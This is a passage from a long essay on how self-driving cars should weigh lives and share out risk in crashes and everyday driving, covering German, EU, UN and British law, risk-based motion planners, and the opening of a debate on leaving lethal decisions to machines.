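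In the next paragraph of its report, the commission refused to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it classed every killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong. But it also said that when several lives are already in imminent danger, it seems reasonable to choose the option that kills the fewest people. The members admitted that they had not reached a consensus on this last point and recommended further study. Kirchmair calls the whole passage confused, which seems right.

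One way to rescue the view is to judge the program separately from the death. The commission compared crash software to an airbag. A death caused by a faulty airbag is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it took every reasonable precaution. Eric Hilgendorf, who chaired the commission's working group on unavoidable harm, had argued in 2015 that saving many people cannot justify killing one, but that there is still a duty to minimize deaths. A court can hold both views, because it can call a death wrongful without punishing anybody. They are less helpful to an engineer, who has to decide whether the car will swerve into one pedestrian to save several others.

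Another reading is that numbers count only among people already in the car's path. If a car cannot miss a group of five but can steer to hit only two of them, it puts nobody new in danger. Someone standing on the pavement, however, was in no danger until the car turned towards him. This reading gives engineers a usable rule and fits the last part of rule 9. But the commission never stated it, and Kirchmair seems to read the exception more broadly, as covering a car that turns away from three people and hits one or two.

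Kirchmair thinks the aircraft is the wrong comparison, because shooting down a plane almost certainly kills everyone aboard, whereas a car's software compares chances of avoiding harm. He argues that Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to life, does not prohibit programming a car to save the greatest number. The difference in certainty is real for a single crash, but much smaller for a manufacturer whose policy covers thousands. Uncertainty also counted against the state in the aircraft case, because officials might have killed the passengers unnecessarily.

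The last part of rule 9 is in tension with the commission's statements that nobody has a duty to sacrifice himself for others and that a passenger's self-protection does not automatically come second. If the passenger counts as involved in creating the risk and a pedestrian does not, the car may not save the passenger at the pedestrian's expense. On the hillside road, following the rule could send the car over the cliff. The outcome depends on who counts as "involved", and the commission did not say whether a child playing in the road is a participant in traffic or a bystander.

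### What became binding

Germany's parliament turned some of these rules into law in July 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If the choice is between harm to one human life and another, the system must not provide for, in Kirchmair's translation, "further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

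Parliament left out both the ban on offsetting victims and any duty to save the larger group. So a manufacturer can claim to reduce harm whether its cars swerve from five people towards one person or brake in a straight line. Kirchmair complains that the law leaves too much to carmakers, and argues that software needs far more precise rules than human drivers do, including numerical ones.

In 2022 the transport ministry filled one gap with a decree on approving and operating such vehicles, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*. It was still in force, with amendments, in May 2026. Kirchmair calls one of its provisions the "Mercedes rule", after the Mercedes-Benz manager who said in 2016 that a car should save the person inside it. Under this provision, a car that can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering people outside must not treat the outsiders' protection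 as less important. This is weaker than the commission's rule about uninvolved people, because it stops a carmaker from favouring passengers but doesn't require it to favour pedestrians.

The European Union adopted very similar rules in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, its 2022 regulation on type approval for fully automated vehicles. (Type approval is the certification a model needs before its maker can sell it.) When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics or put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside. The regulation also leaves open whether the system may consider how many people are at risk.

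United Nations rules give a more definite answer, at least for some cars. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car in limited conditions but can ask a human to take over. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, lists its three conditions for swerving to avoid an imminent collision. Swerving must be at least as safe as braking for the occupants and everyone else. It must not cause a collision with another road user in the car's new path. It also must not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. The second condition makes no exception for numbers, so it rules out swerving from five people into one. UN negotiators aimed to adopt a wider regulation in 2026 for automated driving systems in general.

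Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral student, concludes that braking should be the default in every crash, mainly because the results of swerving are uncertain. A car that leaves its lane may encounter people it hasn't detected, and a car that leaves the road may roll over or lose its grip. He argues that German law supports the same conclusion, since swerving can only be justified as reducing harm if the car can predict the result. Cars can't do that in many crashes today, but this argument for braking would weaken as their predictions improved.

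### The duty of care

Hölzer relies on the limits of the technology, but Chris Gerdes, a Stanford mechanical engineer who has worked on the problem with Ford, bases his answer on what drivers already owe each other. He explains his argument in *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an interview from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). More than a century of traffic laws, appeal judgments and jury instructions has produced what Gerdes calls a social contract. Under it, each driver owes other road users a duty of care, and meets that duty by following the traffic laws except where breaking one is necessary to avoid a collision.

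If a self-driving car always meets this duty, a collision can only happen because of a physical failure, such as a broken brake or a falling tree, or because somebody else breaks their own duty. Gerdes says the car still owes care to a person who has broken the rules and must do everything physically possible to avoid hitting them, but must not involve anybody else in the conflict.

Consider a pedestrian who steps into the road against a red signal. The car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Suppose it takes 0.3 seconds to detect her and start braking, and then slows by 8 metres per second each second. With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, its stopping distance is

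*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 4.2 + 12.1 = 16.2 metres, after rounding.

A self-driving car travelling at 50 km/h stops in time if a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, but hits her at about 30 km/h if she steps out 12 metres ahead. At 12 metres, a human driver who needed a full second to react would hit her at 50 km/h, because he would travel 13.9 metres before braking. On Gerdes's view, the car must use its faster reactions to protect her even though she shouldn't be there.

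The car may also cross the double yellow line to miss the pedestrian if the oncoming lane is empty, since breaking that rule is necessary to avoid a collision and endangers nobody. If another car is in that lane, the self-driving car must stay in its own lane and brake. Suppose the self-driving car is empty, hitting the pedestrian at 30 km/h would give her a 10 per cent chance of dying, and swerving would give each of the two people in the oncoming car a 3 per cent chance. A car following the minimise-deaths rule would swerve, because 0.06 expected deaths are fewer than 0.10. A car following maximin would also swerve, because nobody would then face a risk above 3 per cent. Gerdes's car would brake and hit the pedestrian, because the oncoming lane is occupied.

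Gerdes thinks people who follow the rules are entitled to expect that others won't shift danger onto them. He adds that no car can reliably predict who will die in a collision, and that a manufacturer whose car killed one person to save five would probably face heavy liability. The first reason is the strongest, because it would still apply even if cars could predict deaths perfectly.

The argument is less persuasive when the person who broke the rules is hardly to blame. In the aircraft judgment, the court treated attackers differently from passengers because the attackers had chosen what they did and could stop. A six-year-old chasing a ball has broken the same traffic rule as a reckless adult, but nobody would say she chose the danger in that sense. Gerdes can reply that the car isn't punishing her, because it brakes as hard for her as for anyone and stays in its lane because the people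 in the other car have done nothing to lose their protection. This reply is persuasive when the risks to each side are similar, as in the example. It is harder to accept if five children run out and the car could save them all by exposing one adult on the pavement to a small risk of injury.

The duty of care also applies long before the emergency. If parked vans hid the pavement, a careful driver would already have slowed down. At 30 km/h the same car needs about 7 metres to stop, so the pedestrian who stepped out 12 metres ahead would be unhurt. Gerdes says engineers can break the duty into simple rules, such as keeping a safe following distance and driving at a reasonable speed. These rules would prevent many of the situations in which the car has to choose.

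### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has also built its law around the standard of a good driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles, which they will use to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer than they would be without them.

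The phrase resembles Britain's test for careless driving, which is whether someone drove worse than people would expect of a competent and careful driver. That standard is higher than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their phones. A manufacturer therefore can't meet it just by showing that its cars crash slightly less often than people do.

The Act leaves the details to the statement, and ministers must consult on it before presenting it to Parliament. The Department for Transport called for evidence in June 2025, and the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

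The Act has no rule about whom a car should protect when it cannot protect everyone, and the standard of a careful and competent driver doesn't supply one. People have a good idea of how such a driver approaches a school or a blind bend, but much less idea of whom she would hit if her brakes failed, because courts usually ask whether a driver's reaction was reasonable in the few seconds she had.

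### When every option breaks a duty

The main difficulty for this approach is that sometimes nobody on the road created the conflict. In the Moral Machine case from the first section, a car with failed brakes can kill either three people on a crossing or its own three passengers. If the pedestrians are crossing lawfully, nobody has broken a duty except perhaps the company that made or maintained the brakes. Gerdes would resolve the conflict with the person who created it, but the car can't do that here because the company isn't on the road.

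Defenders can say that the car should keep following the law for as long as it can, by sounding its horn, slowing down with the parking brake or the motor, and staying in its lane. That may well be the best policy for a system that is unsure what it will hit, and it avoids hitting people who were not already in the car's path. In the brake-failure case, though, it also means driving into three people who were entitled to cross. Gerdes accepts that a car will behave in some way in such a crash whether or not anyone designed that behaviour, so staying in lane is also a choice about who gets hit.

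German law covers more of this case but doesn't settle it. It would forbid the car to favour its passengers or consider anyone's age. With three people on each side, it would then allow either result. If there were five people on the crossing, the duty to reduce harm might favour hitting the barrier, but the commission's ban on offsetting, which parliament didn't enact, would count against that. A legislature could settle such cases by choosing a tie-break, such as staying in lane or protecting people outside the car, but it would need to defend its choice on moral grounds because existing law doesn't contain one.

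### Children and the ban on using age

A ban on using age stops a car from sacrificing people because they are old, but it also stops a car from favouring a child. Many people would want a car to favour the child, and respondents to the Moral Machine strongly preferred sparing the young. The usual reply is that people's equal worth cannot depend on popular opinion. If a car may save a child of 8 rather than a woman of 40, it is hard to explain why it may not save the woman rather than a man of 70.

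Another, more practical reply is that the German ban applies only when a choice between human lives is unavoidable. A car may still slow down near a playground or leave extra room beside a small cyclist, because children are less predictable and harder to see. These precautions protect children, and the other potential victims lose only a few seconds.

The ban is harder to interpret when age affects the chance of survival. Suppose a car must hit one of two pedestrians at 30 km/h, and the impact would have a 5 per cent chance of killing a young adult and a 20 per cent chance of killing an 80-year-old. Leben's version of maximin uses age to make such estimates, so it would steer towards the young adult, as would a car that minimised expected deaths. A German manufacturer could argue that this weighs risks and not people. But the car would still be choosing its victim by age, which seems to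 count as "weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". If it does, the car must treat both pedestrians as equally fragile. Choosing between them at random would raise expected deaths per crash from 0.05 to 0.125.

### Discrimination without a named feature

A car can also treat people unequally when its software doesn't mention who they are. *According to Whose Morals?* warns that a system which assigns value to lives may discriminate unintentionally, and that people could challenge the result under fundamental rights law. Hölzer shows that discrimination can happen even when nobody tries to assign such values. Sensors detect children less easily because they are smaller, and the software may recognise members of a group less reliably if they seldom appear in its training images. Engineers can miss both problems if they calculate only an overall accuracy score, without separate scores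 for people of different sizes and skin tones.

The effects can be large. Suppose the car from the earlier example is now travelling at 70 km/h and needs about 29 metres to stop. If it detects adults at 35 metres and small children at 25, it stops for every adult but hits a child at about 30 km/h. This happens even though no engineer has given children a lower weight and the planner has chosen the best action available given the information it received.

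A ban on weighting people by personal features does little about this. Hölzer writes that current systems cannot reliably detect age, sex or social status, and cannot always count the people present. The law therefore forbids a choice that cars mostly cannot make, and may not address a difference in treatment that already exists. To find and correct that difference, engineers need to label people in their test images by the same features that the car must ignore in a crash.

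The two uses are compatible. A hospital can record patients' ethnicity to check whether it treats them equally without letting doctors use it to decide whom to treat. Regulators could similarly require manufacturers to report detection distances for children, wheelchair users and people with dark skin, and limit how much these distances may differ. Hölzer doubts that engineers can eliminate the differences, because sensors will always receive less information from a small body, and he asks policymakers to decide how much inequality is acceptable. In the example, the simplest remedy is to drive more slowly. At 60 km/h the car could stop in about 22 metres, which is soon enough to avoid hitting the child as well.

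## The view that the car should share out risk fairly

Some engineers and philosophers want to approach the whole crash-priority problem by asking how much risk (expected harm) the car imposes on each person around it throughout every journey, rather than who should die in a crash. For example, slowing down near children makes them safer before any emergency begins.

Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, give the main arguments for focusing on risk instead of trolley cases. Trolley cases leave out uncertainty and offer only two options, while a car can choose from a continuous range of paths. Software can't always predict that a critical situation is coming, so a rule that applies only in dilemmas may start too late. A rule about risk applies at every moment, including when every path is likely to hurt somebody. A European Commission expert group took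 a similar view in 2020, treating dilemmas as the limiting case of risk management.

Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, describes an example from a Google patent. A self-driving car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving left could show whether the truck is waiting for a red light or has broken down, but the car might get hit. The patent gives each bad outcome points for severity and multiplies them by its probability. A collision with an oncoming vehicle is worth 20,000 points and has a probability of 0.01 per cent, so its weighted score is 2. Interfering with a planned right turn is worth 50 points and is certain if the route includes that turn, so its weighted score is 50. The calculation is simple, but somebody had to decide that this collision is only 400 times as bad as a disrupted turn.

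### Risk in ordinary driving

Suppose a car is driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right increases the danger to the cyclist, who would be hurt much more badly than the car's passengers in a collision. Moving left increases the danger to the passengers, because the truck is much heavier than the car. Geisslinger and colleagues note that another Google patent, from 2014, described how a car might choose its position within a lane to minimise its own risk. In this example, a car using that method would move towards the cyclist.

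New America's *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* (2018) argues that a self-driving car between a truck and a smaller car could defensibly stay in the middle of its lane, keep further from the truck, or keep further from the smaller car. It criticises developers for often not stating the judgement behind their choice. It makes the same point about navigation apps. The fastest route may have more junctions, left turns and pedestrians than a slower one, and apps such as Waze have sent groups of cars through quiet neighbourhoods where children may be playing.

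Following distance involves a similar choice. At 100 km/h, driving one second behind another car leaves a gap of 28 metres, and driving two seconds behind leaves 56. The shorter gap uses less road but puts the people in both cars in more danger if the first one brakes hard. Where traffic drives on the right, a car making an unprotected left turn, with no green arrow to hold back oncoming traffic, must choose a gap to turn through. Accepting short gaps endangers oncoming drivers and the car's own passengers, while waiting for long ones delays everyone behind.

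In *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (2018), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that choices like these deserve more attention than extreme cases. One reason is that the same setting applies to every car that runs the software. If a company's cars make ten million left turns a day, a setting that adds a one-in-a-billion chance of a death to each turn will cause three to four more deaths a year.

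In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan compare this kind of risk-shifting to bull bars, the metal frames that some drivers fit to the front of a vehicle. The European Union banned bull bars because they increase the danger to pedestrians and cyclists. A car's tendency to move away from trucks would be harder for an inspector to detect than a bull bar, because it may only show up in crash statistics.

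### Two cars with the same number of deaths

*Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, an essay in Behavioral Scientist by one of the Moral Machine researchers, gives a hypothetical example of those statistics. After millions of miles, 80 per cent of the people killed in crashes involving car model A are cyclists and 20 per cent are the car's passengers. For model B, the proportions are reversed.

Suppose each model has been involved in 100 deaths. A rule that only counts deaths would rate them equally. Each crash might also look acceptable on its own, because both cars may have braked as hard as they could every time. The difference between the models could come entirely from how much room they left beside bicycles. According to the essay, car A would probably sell better because it protects the people who buy it.

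Car B may seem fairer, because its passengers chose to ride in it and benefit from the trip. But the percentages don't show how many people in each group would have died without either model. Suppose that human drivers covering the same distance would have killed 90 cyclists and 60 passengers. Compared with human drivers, Car A saves 10 cyclists and 40 passengers, while Car B saves 70 cyclists but kills 20 more passengers. Someone who thinks new technology must not make any group worse off should prefer A, while someone who thinks passengers should bear most of the danger their own journeys create should prefer B.

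### How the Munich planner scores a path

Geisslinger and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, outlined a motion planner based on risk in 2021. They built and tested a fuller version in Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023. The code is open for anyone to inspect. The planner repeats four steps:

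1. Generate many candidate paths, and estimate the risk that each path imposes on every road user.
2. Sort the paths into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a cap on acceptable risk.
3. Score the paths in the highest level that contains any.
4. Follow the path with the lowest score for one time step, then start again.

For the first step, a neural network predicts where each road user will go. It gives each one's most likely path, with a bell-shaped spread of probability around that path. The planner uses this to calculate the probability of a collision, *p*, at each moment.

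The planner then estimates the harm, *H*, on a scale from 0 to 1. It first works out how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed. If the person's own vehicle (or body, for a pedestrian) has mass m₁ and speed v₁, the other party has mass m₂ and speed v₂, and their directions differ by an angle α, the change is

Δv = m₂/(m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos α).

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist from behind who is riding at 18 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The cyclist's speed changes by about 30 km/h and the car's by about 2. The planner converts this change into harm with the formula

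H = 1/(1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c₂)),

where the constants come from US crash records and c₂ depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. *H* follows the probability of an injury that doctors would rate as serious or worse. The planner uses one version of the formula for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. Unlike Leben's procedure, it leaves out age, and it doesn't try to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

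Multiplying *p* by *H* gives the risk at each moment, and the planner takes the highest value along the path as that person's risk, *R*. It doesn't add up the risks from each moment because they aren't independent. Two vehicles on course to overlap in two seconds will probably still overlap a tenth of a second later.

The cap in the second step is needed because a car that accepted no risk would never move, which engineers call the freezing robot problem. The car may take a path above the cap only if no path below it is available. For instance, if overtaking a cyclist would exceed the cap, the car stays behind. Geisslinger and colleagues observe that societies already set such caps implicitly through speed limits and safe-distance rules.

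In normal driving, the score for the third step adds up costs for risk, comfort and travel time. If no valid path is left, the planner drops comfort and travel time and considers only risk. The risk cost is

J = w₁(J_total − J_resp) + w₂J_equal + w₃J_worst,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each principle matters. For *n* road users, the terms are as follows:

- J_total is everyone's risk added together and divided by *n*.
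- J_equal is the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over every pair.
- J_worst is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. Since harm is at most 1, a higher power makes this term smaller.
- J_resp is the sum of each person's risk multiplied by *r*, their share of responsibility for it, which is always less than 1.

The last term makes the planner give less weight to risks that people bring on themselves. It assigns responsibility to people who break traffic rules, drive a heavy vehicle, or had room to avoid the conflict, as drivers who hit the car in front usually did. One purpose is to discourage people from stepping out in front of self-driving cars just because they know the cars will stop.

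The responsibility term printed in the 2022 version is flawed because, unlike the total, it isn't divided by *n*. With five road users, the total includes one fifth of a jaywalker's risk, but a responsibility of 0.4 would subtract two fifths of it. The car would then improve its score by endangering her, which Geisslinger and colleagues say must never happen. Dividing both terms by *n* fixes this, and her risk then counts for 60 per cent of anyone else's.

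### Why the planner needs several principles

The 2021 paper shows how each principle fails when used alone. A car that only equalised risk would choose certain death for two people over a one per cent chance of a scratch for one and no danger for the other, because both would then face the same risk. A car that only protected the worst-off could accept far more harm overall, as Leben's rule can, and in this version it would also ignore how unlikely the worst harm was. A car that only minimised total harm would ignore who bears it.

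Geisslinger and colleagues also apply the combination to a trolley case with one person on one path and five on the other. The total harm is 1 if the car kills the one and 5 if it kills the five. The equality and worst-off terms are the same either way, so any positive weight on the total makes the car hit the one. If the five would each suffer a harm of only 0.2, the totals are equal, and the other two terms make the car hit the five, because five moderate injuries are more evenly shared than one death.

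So the planner still decides who dies when deaths are certain, and it makes the same choice as a rule that minimises deaths. Geisslinger and colleagues think this is compatible with human dignity. They rely on the German Ethics Commission's view that a program may minimise victims if nobody knows who they will be when the program is written. Anyone who rejected that argument for crashes has no reason to accept it here just because the formula refers to risk. Asking how to share risk does add an account of fairness for all the driving in which nobody is certain to be hurt, which the earlier rules barely covered.

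### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and researchers had designed others to be dangerous. The scenarios covered cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. They compared three programs: the ethical planner with equal weights, a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk.

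Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner left the car with roughly the same risk as the selfish planner did, and greatly reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in cars, because a collision hurts them more.

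The simulated crashes support the finding less clearly than the predicted risks do. IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a summary from the university institute that funded the work, reports that cyclists face higher risks under selfish software. This is true of the predicted risks, but when Geisslinger and colleagues added up the harm from simulated crashes, pedestrians and cyclists fared about the same under both planners. The researchers attribute this to errors in the risk model and to the small number of crashes.

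The researchers also judged the ethical planner mainly by the quantity it was designed to reduce. The simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the researchers had to switch off the responsibility term. If the risk estimates are right, the results show that the planner can find safer paths for other people while adding little risk for its passengers. The test didn't measure how many injuries the planner would prevent on a real road.

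### One overtake

Suppose a car can overtake a cyclist closely or leave more room. The numbers in this invented example are each person's chance of serious injury per million overtakes.

| Position | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Passenger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Wide | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Over 100 million overtakes, passing close injures 600 people and passing wide injures 500. Passing wide reduces injuries among cyclists from 400 to 100, but raises them from 100 to 200 among both oncoming drivers and passengers. The average risk per person falls from 2 to 1.67 injuries per million overtakes, and the average difference in risk between two people falls from 2 to 0.67. If the worst possible collision is equally severe in both positions, the worst-off term is the same for both, so the planner passes wide whatever positive weights it uses.

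The passenger has little to complain about, since the overtake is for her benefit. The oncoming driver has a better complaint, because her risk has doubled and she gains nothing from the overtake. Defenders can answer that her earlier, lower risk depended on leaving the cyclist with four times as much, and that on other days she may be cycling herself. The first answer is stronger, since many drivers never cycle. It would still not have satisfied the German commission, which required a program to reduce the risk to every road user equally.

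Making risks more equal can also raise the total. Suppose that passing wide changes the risks to 2, 2.5 and 2.5, and injures 700 people instead of 600. The average risk rises from 2 to 2.33, but the average difference falls from 2 to 0.33. If total risk and equality have equal weight, the car passes wide, which spreads the risk more evenly but injures 100 more people. It would pass close only if its makers gave the total more than five times as much weight as equality.

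On many roads, the car could wait behind the cyclist. If the cap were 1.5 in a million, both overtakes in the table would exceed it, so the car would have to wait, provided that staying behind was within the cap. Everyone would then be safer, but the passenger would lose time.

A fair overtake doesn't guarantee that people face similar risks over a year. Suppose cars pass the cyclist 1,000 times a year and the passenger rides through 100 overtakes. If every overtake is wide, the cyclist's yearly risk is about 1,000 in a million and the passenger's is 200 in a million, although the cyclist faces the lower risk each time. To correct for this, a planner would need a weight for cyclists in general, based on how much danger they face across the whole road system.

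### Newer planners

The Munich planner follows a formula that engineers wrote in full. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, instead train a system through reinforcement learning. Their system, EthicAR, has one score for driving well and a separate ethical cost based on the probability and severity of collisions with any road user. It tries to maximise the expected reward while keeping the expected total cost, *D*, below a limit, η. During training, the algorithm maximises

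reward − λ(*D* − η),

and raises the penalty λ whenever the cost exceeds the limit. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the training repeats them more often than ordinary ones. The trained network chooses a target speed and a position across the lane, and conventional control software carries them out.

Li and Okhrin report that EthicAR reduced ethical risk compared with other methods and still drove well in scenarios built from real traffic data. But the system predicted where pedestrians and cyclists would go by using their actual recorded paths with some random error added. No car on a road has that information, so the results may overstate how well the system protects pedestrians and cyclists, the people it is meant to protect. Training also makes individual choices harder to explain. After a crash, investigators could check which term of the Munich formula decided the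 car's path, but a trained network has no such breakdown for its choice of position.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise existing planners for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes another vehicle through its blind spot and cuts in front. The self-driving car calculates risk using its own plan and may rate the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver hasn't seen it coming. Tolksdorf and colleagues make the car estimate how uncertain other people are about what it will do. It calculates an egoistic risk from its own viewpoint and an altruistic risk from everyone else's, and minimises the average of the two, which they call the collective risk.

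They simulated 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge, and 65 from recordings of a US highway. Compared with minimising egoistic risk, minimising collective risk raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Minimising only altruistic risk gave the worst overall result, because it put the car in considerable danger and often did little more to protect anyone else. The car also adapted sensibly in one merging scene, taking a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements and slowing down to take a larger gap when they couldn't.

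The finding is limited because the researchers chose the other drivers' levels of uncertainty by hand, as good models of what people expect a car to do barely exist yet, and because the simulated traffic again didn't react. Their criticism of the Munich planner is also partly wrong. They say it ignores that one collision can harm two people differently, but its harm formula gives the lighter party the larger change in speed. They are right that it ignores what other people can see, but it is less clear whether that should count as risk. A driver who hasn't noticed the car is in more danger if he might change lanes, but if he would have driven straight on anyway, the car has only frightened him.

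Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, about what a planner should consider. They sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons. The interviewees also discussed a case in which a passenger is on the way to an important meeting and the car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty.

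The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about crossing the lines on the road. Suryana and colleagues conclude that a car may depart from the law in limited ways when strict obedience would undermine something more important and the departure is justified. Gerdes allows a car to cross the lines to avoid a collision, so crossing them only because the passenger is late would go further than his view. The study is too small to show what experts generally believe, but it identifies considerations that a risk formula leaves out, such as whether the public will accept how the car behaves.

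### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues weighted every principle equally as an example, and left the weights and the cap to a future social consensus. This leaves much of the moral question unanswered. The overtake that injures 700 people instead of 600 is right under equal weights but wrong if the total counts six times as much as equality, and the planner gives no way to tell which weights are correct.

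Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, object to combining the principles. As Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the objection, the planner takes some principles out of context, and the principles can directly oppose each other in some scenarios. Someone who favours maximin thinks the worst-off have a claim that small benefits to many other people can't outweigh. Making the worst-off count for a third of the score doesn't respect that claim, because in a weighted sum enough small benefits can always outweigh it. Geisslinger and colleagues can reply that every principle gives absurd results alone. That is a good reason to limit each one, but it doesn't show that adding them together is the right way to do so.

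Even a car with agreed weights needs a way to measure risk. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares several measures, including expected harm and the worst case. In its example, different measures rank the same four paths differently, and one ranking depends on accepting any collision with a probability of at most 0.001. The paper concludes that no path is best under every measure, and that a maker should be able to explain its choice to regulators.

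Geisslinger and colleagues describe an "ethical knob", suggested by Contissa and others, that lets each passenger choose a setting from altruist to egoist, with higher insurance premiums for selfish settings. Gogoll and Müller argue for one compulsory setting because it would be in society's interest. Their view is more convincing for risks to other people. A passenger may reasonably accept more danger herself, but the knob also lets her put a cyclist in more danger, and the cyclist has no control over the setting and isn't protected by her premium. If most passengers chose selfish settings, most cars would be like car A.

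Himmelreich, in *Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, argues that a city or society has to agree on such questions because they affect everyone in it. That seems right, and it means a carmaker couldn't settle them just by surveying its customers. It also suggests starting with the cap, since legislators have experience setting speed limits but none choosing a weight for equality.

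### How uncertain the estimates are

A planner can share out risk fairly only if it can estimate roughly how large each risk is. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that a car can't detect how many people another vehicle contains, where they are sitting, or whether they are wearing seat belts, so the planner can't tell a full minibus from one carrying only a driver. They also say that current methods can't predict whether a given crash will kill someone or seriously injure them, so the planner doesn't distinguish between death and serious injury.

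Such errors can change what the car does. In the table, passing wide has the lower total, 5 against 6. If the harm model made cyclists seem twice as vulnerable as they are, their true risk would be 2 when the car passes close and 0.5 when it passes wide. The true totals would then be 4 and 4.5, but a car that minimised the estimated total would still pass wide, injuring 50 more people per 100 million overtakes. Errors in the other direction would expose cyclists to too much risk. Every car with the same software would repeat either mistake, unlike a random error in a single crash.

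Estimates of responsibility are even less reliable. Geisslinger and colleagues contrast a pedestrian who carelessly runs into the road with one who is fleeing an attacker. Both have broken the same rule, and the car cannot tell them apart. A low limit on how much responsibility can reduce a person's protection would make such mistakes less serious.

Defenders can fairly point out that every planner depends on uncertain estimates, including one that keeps a fixed distance from every bicycle. Engineers can also correct an explicit estimate when it doesn't match crash records. But if the estimates could be wrong by half, a difference of a few per cent between two paths doesn't justify moving danger from one person to another. A cautious planner would treat such paths as equal and keep to its lane, or slow down, which usually reduces the danger to everyone.

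### Whether people must consent

New America objects that a car that leaves more room for trucks moves risk onto other road users "without their consent or even awareness". A strict requirement of individual consent would rule out all driving, because drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission before passing them. Defenders of risk distribution therefore need a weaker requirement that still respects the people exposed to the risk.

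Supporters of this view could appeal to mutual benefit. People accept some danger from other people's journeys in return for being able to make their own, and the bargain is fair if everyone gains from it. This argument works well for two drivers on the same road, but less well for a child walking to school, who faces risk from cars and imposes almost none on anyone.

Passengers are different because a company can ask them whether they accept a risk. Krügel and Uhl, at the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, surveyed people in Germany about how self-driving cars should distribute risk in regular traffic. Participants were willing to accept some risk for the benefit of other road users. Bonnefon and colleagues had found a conflict between what people approve of and what they would buy in crashes where death was certain. Krügel and Uhl suggest that this conflict may be weaker when the car only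 shifts risks. A small increase in risk is easier to accept than a car programmed to kill its owner, though the survey participants did not actually have to take the risk.

Passengers can consent to the car's risks in a way that cyclists can't, which is a reason to shift risk towards passengers when the totals are similar. A passenger can read the car's safety figures and take a train instead, whereas a cyclist doesn't know which software is behind her and can avoid it only by giving up cycling. If the company published the weights, the cap and the injury figures for each group, the cyclist still wouldn't have consented, but she and her representatives could challenge the risks the company had chosen for her.

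## The view that some decisions should never be left to a machine

Minimising deaths, obeying traffic law and sharing out risk are all proposals for how a car should choose. Turner also asked whether no machine should make some choices, however well it makes them. Philosophers and lawyers have mostly debated this question in relation to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated them. Those who would reserve such decisions for people argue that delegating them violates the victim's dignity, that machines lack the judgement needed, or that nobody would be answerable for the death.

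### The dignity argument

Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, asks whether such weapons can pick targets as lawfully as soldiers do, and then whether they should decide who dies even if they can. Heyns was a South African human rights lawyer who had reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings. He thought they should not, for roughly this reason:

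1. Killing someone respects her dignity only if a person has considered whether her death is necessary.
2. A machine can't consider this, because it doesn't understand what a life is worth or what it means to end one.
3. So a machine shouldn't decide to kill anyone, including an enemy soldier whom the laws of war allow people to kill.

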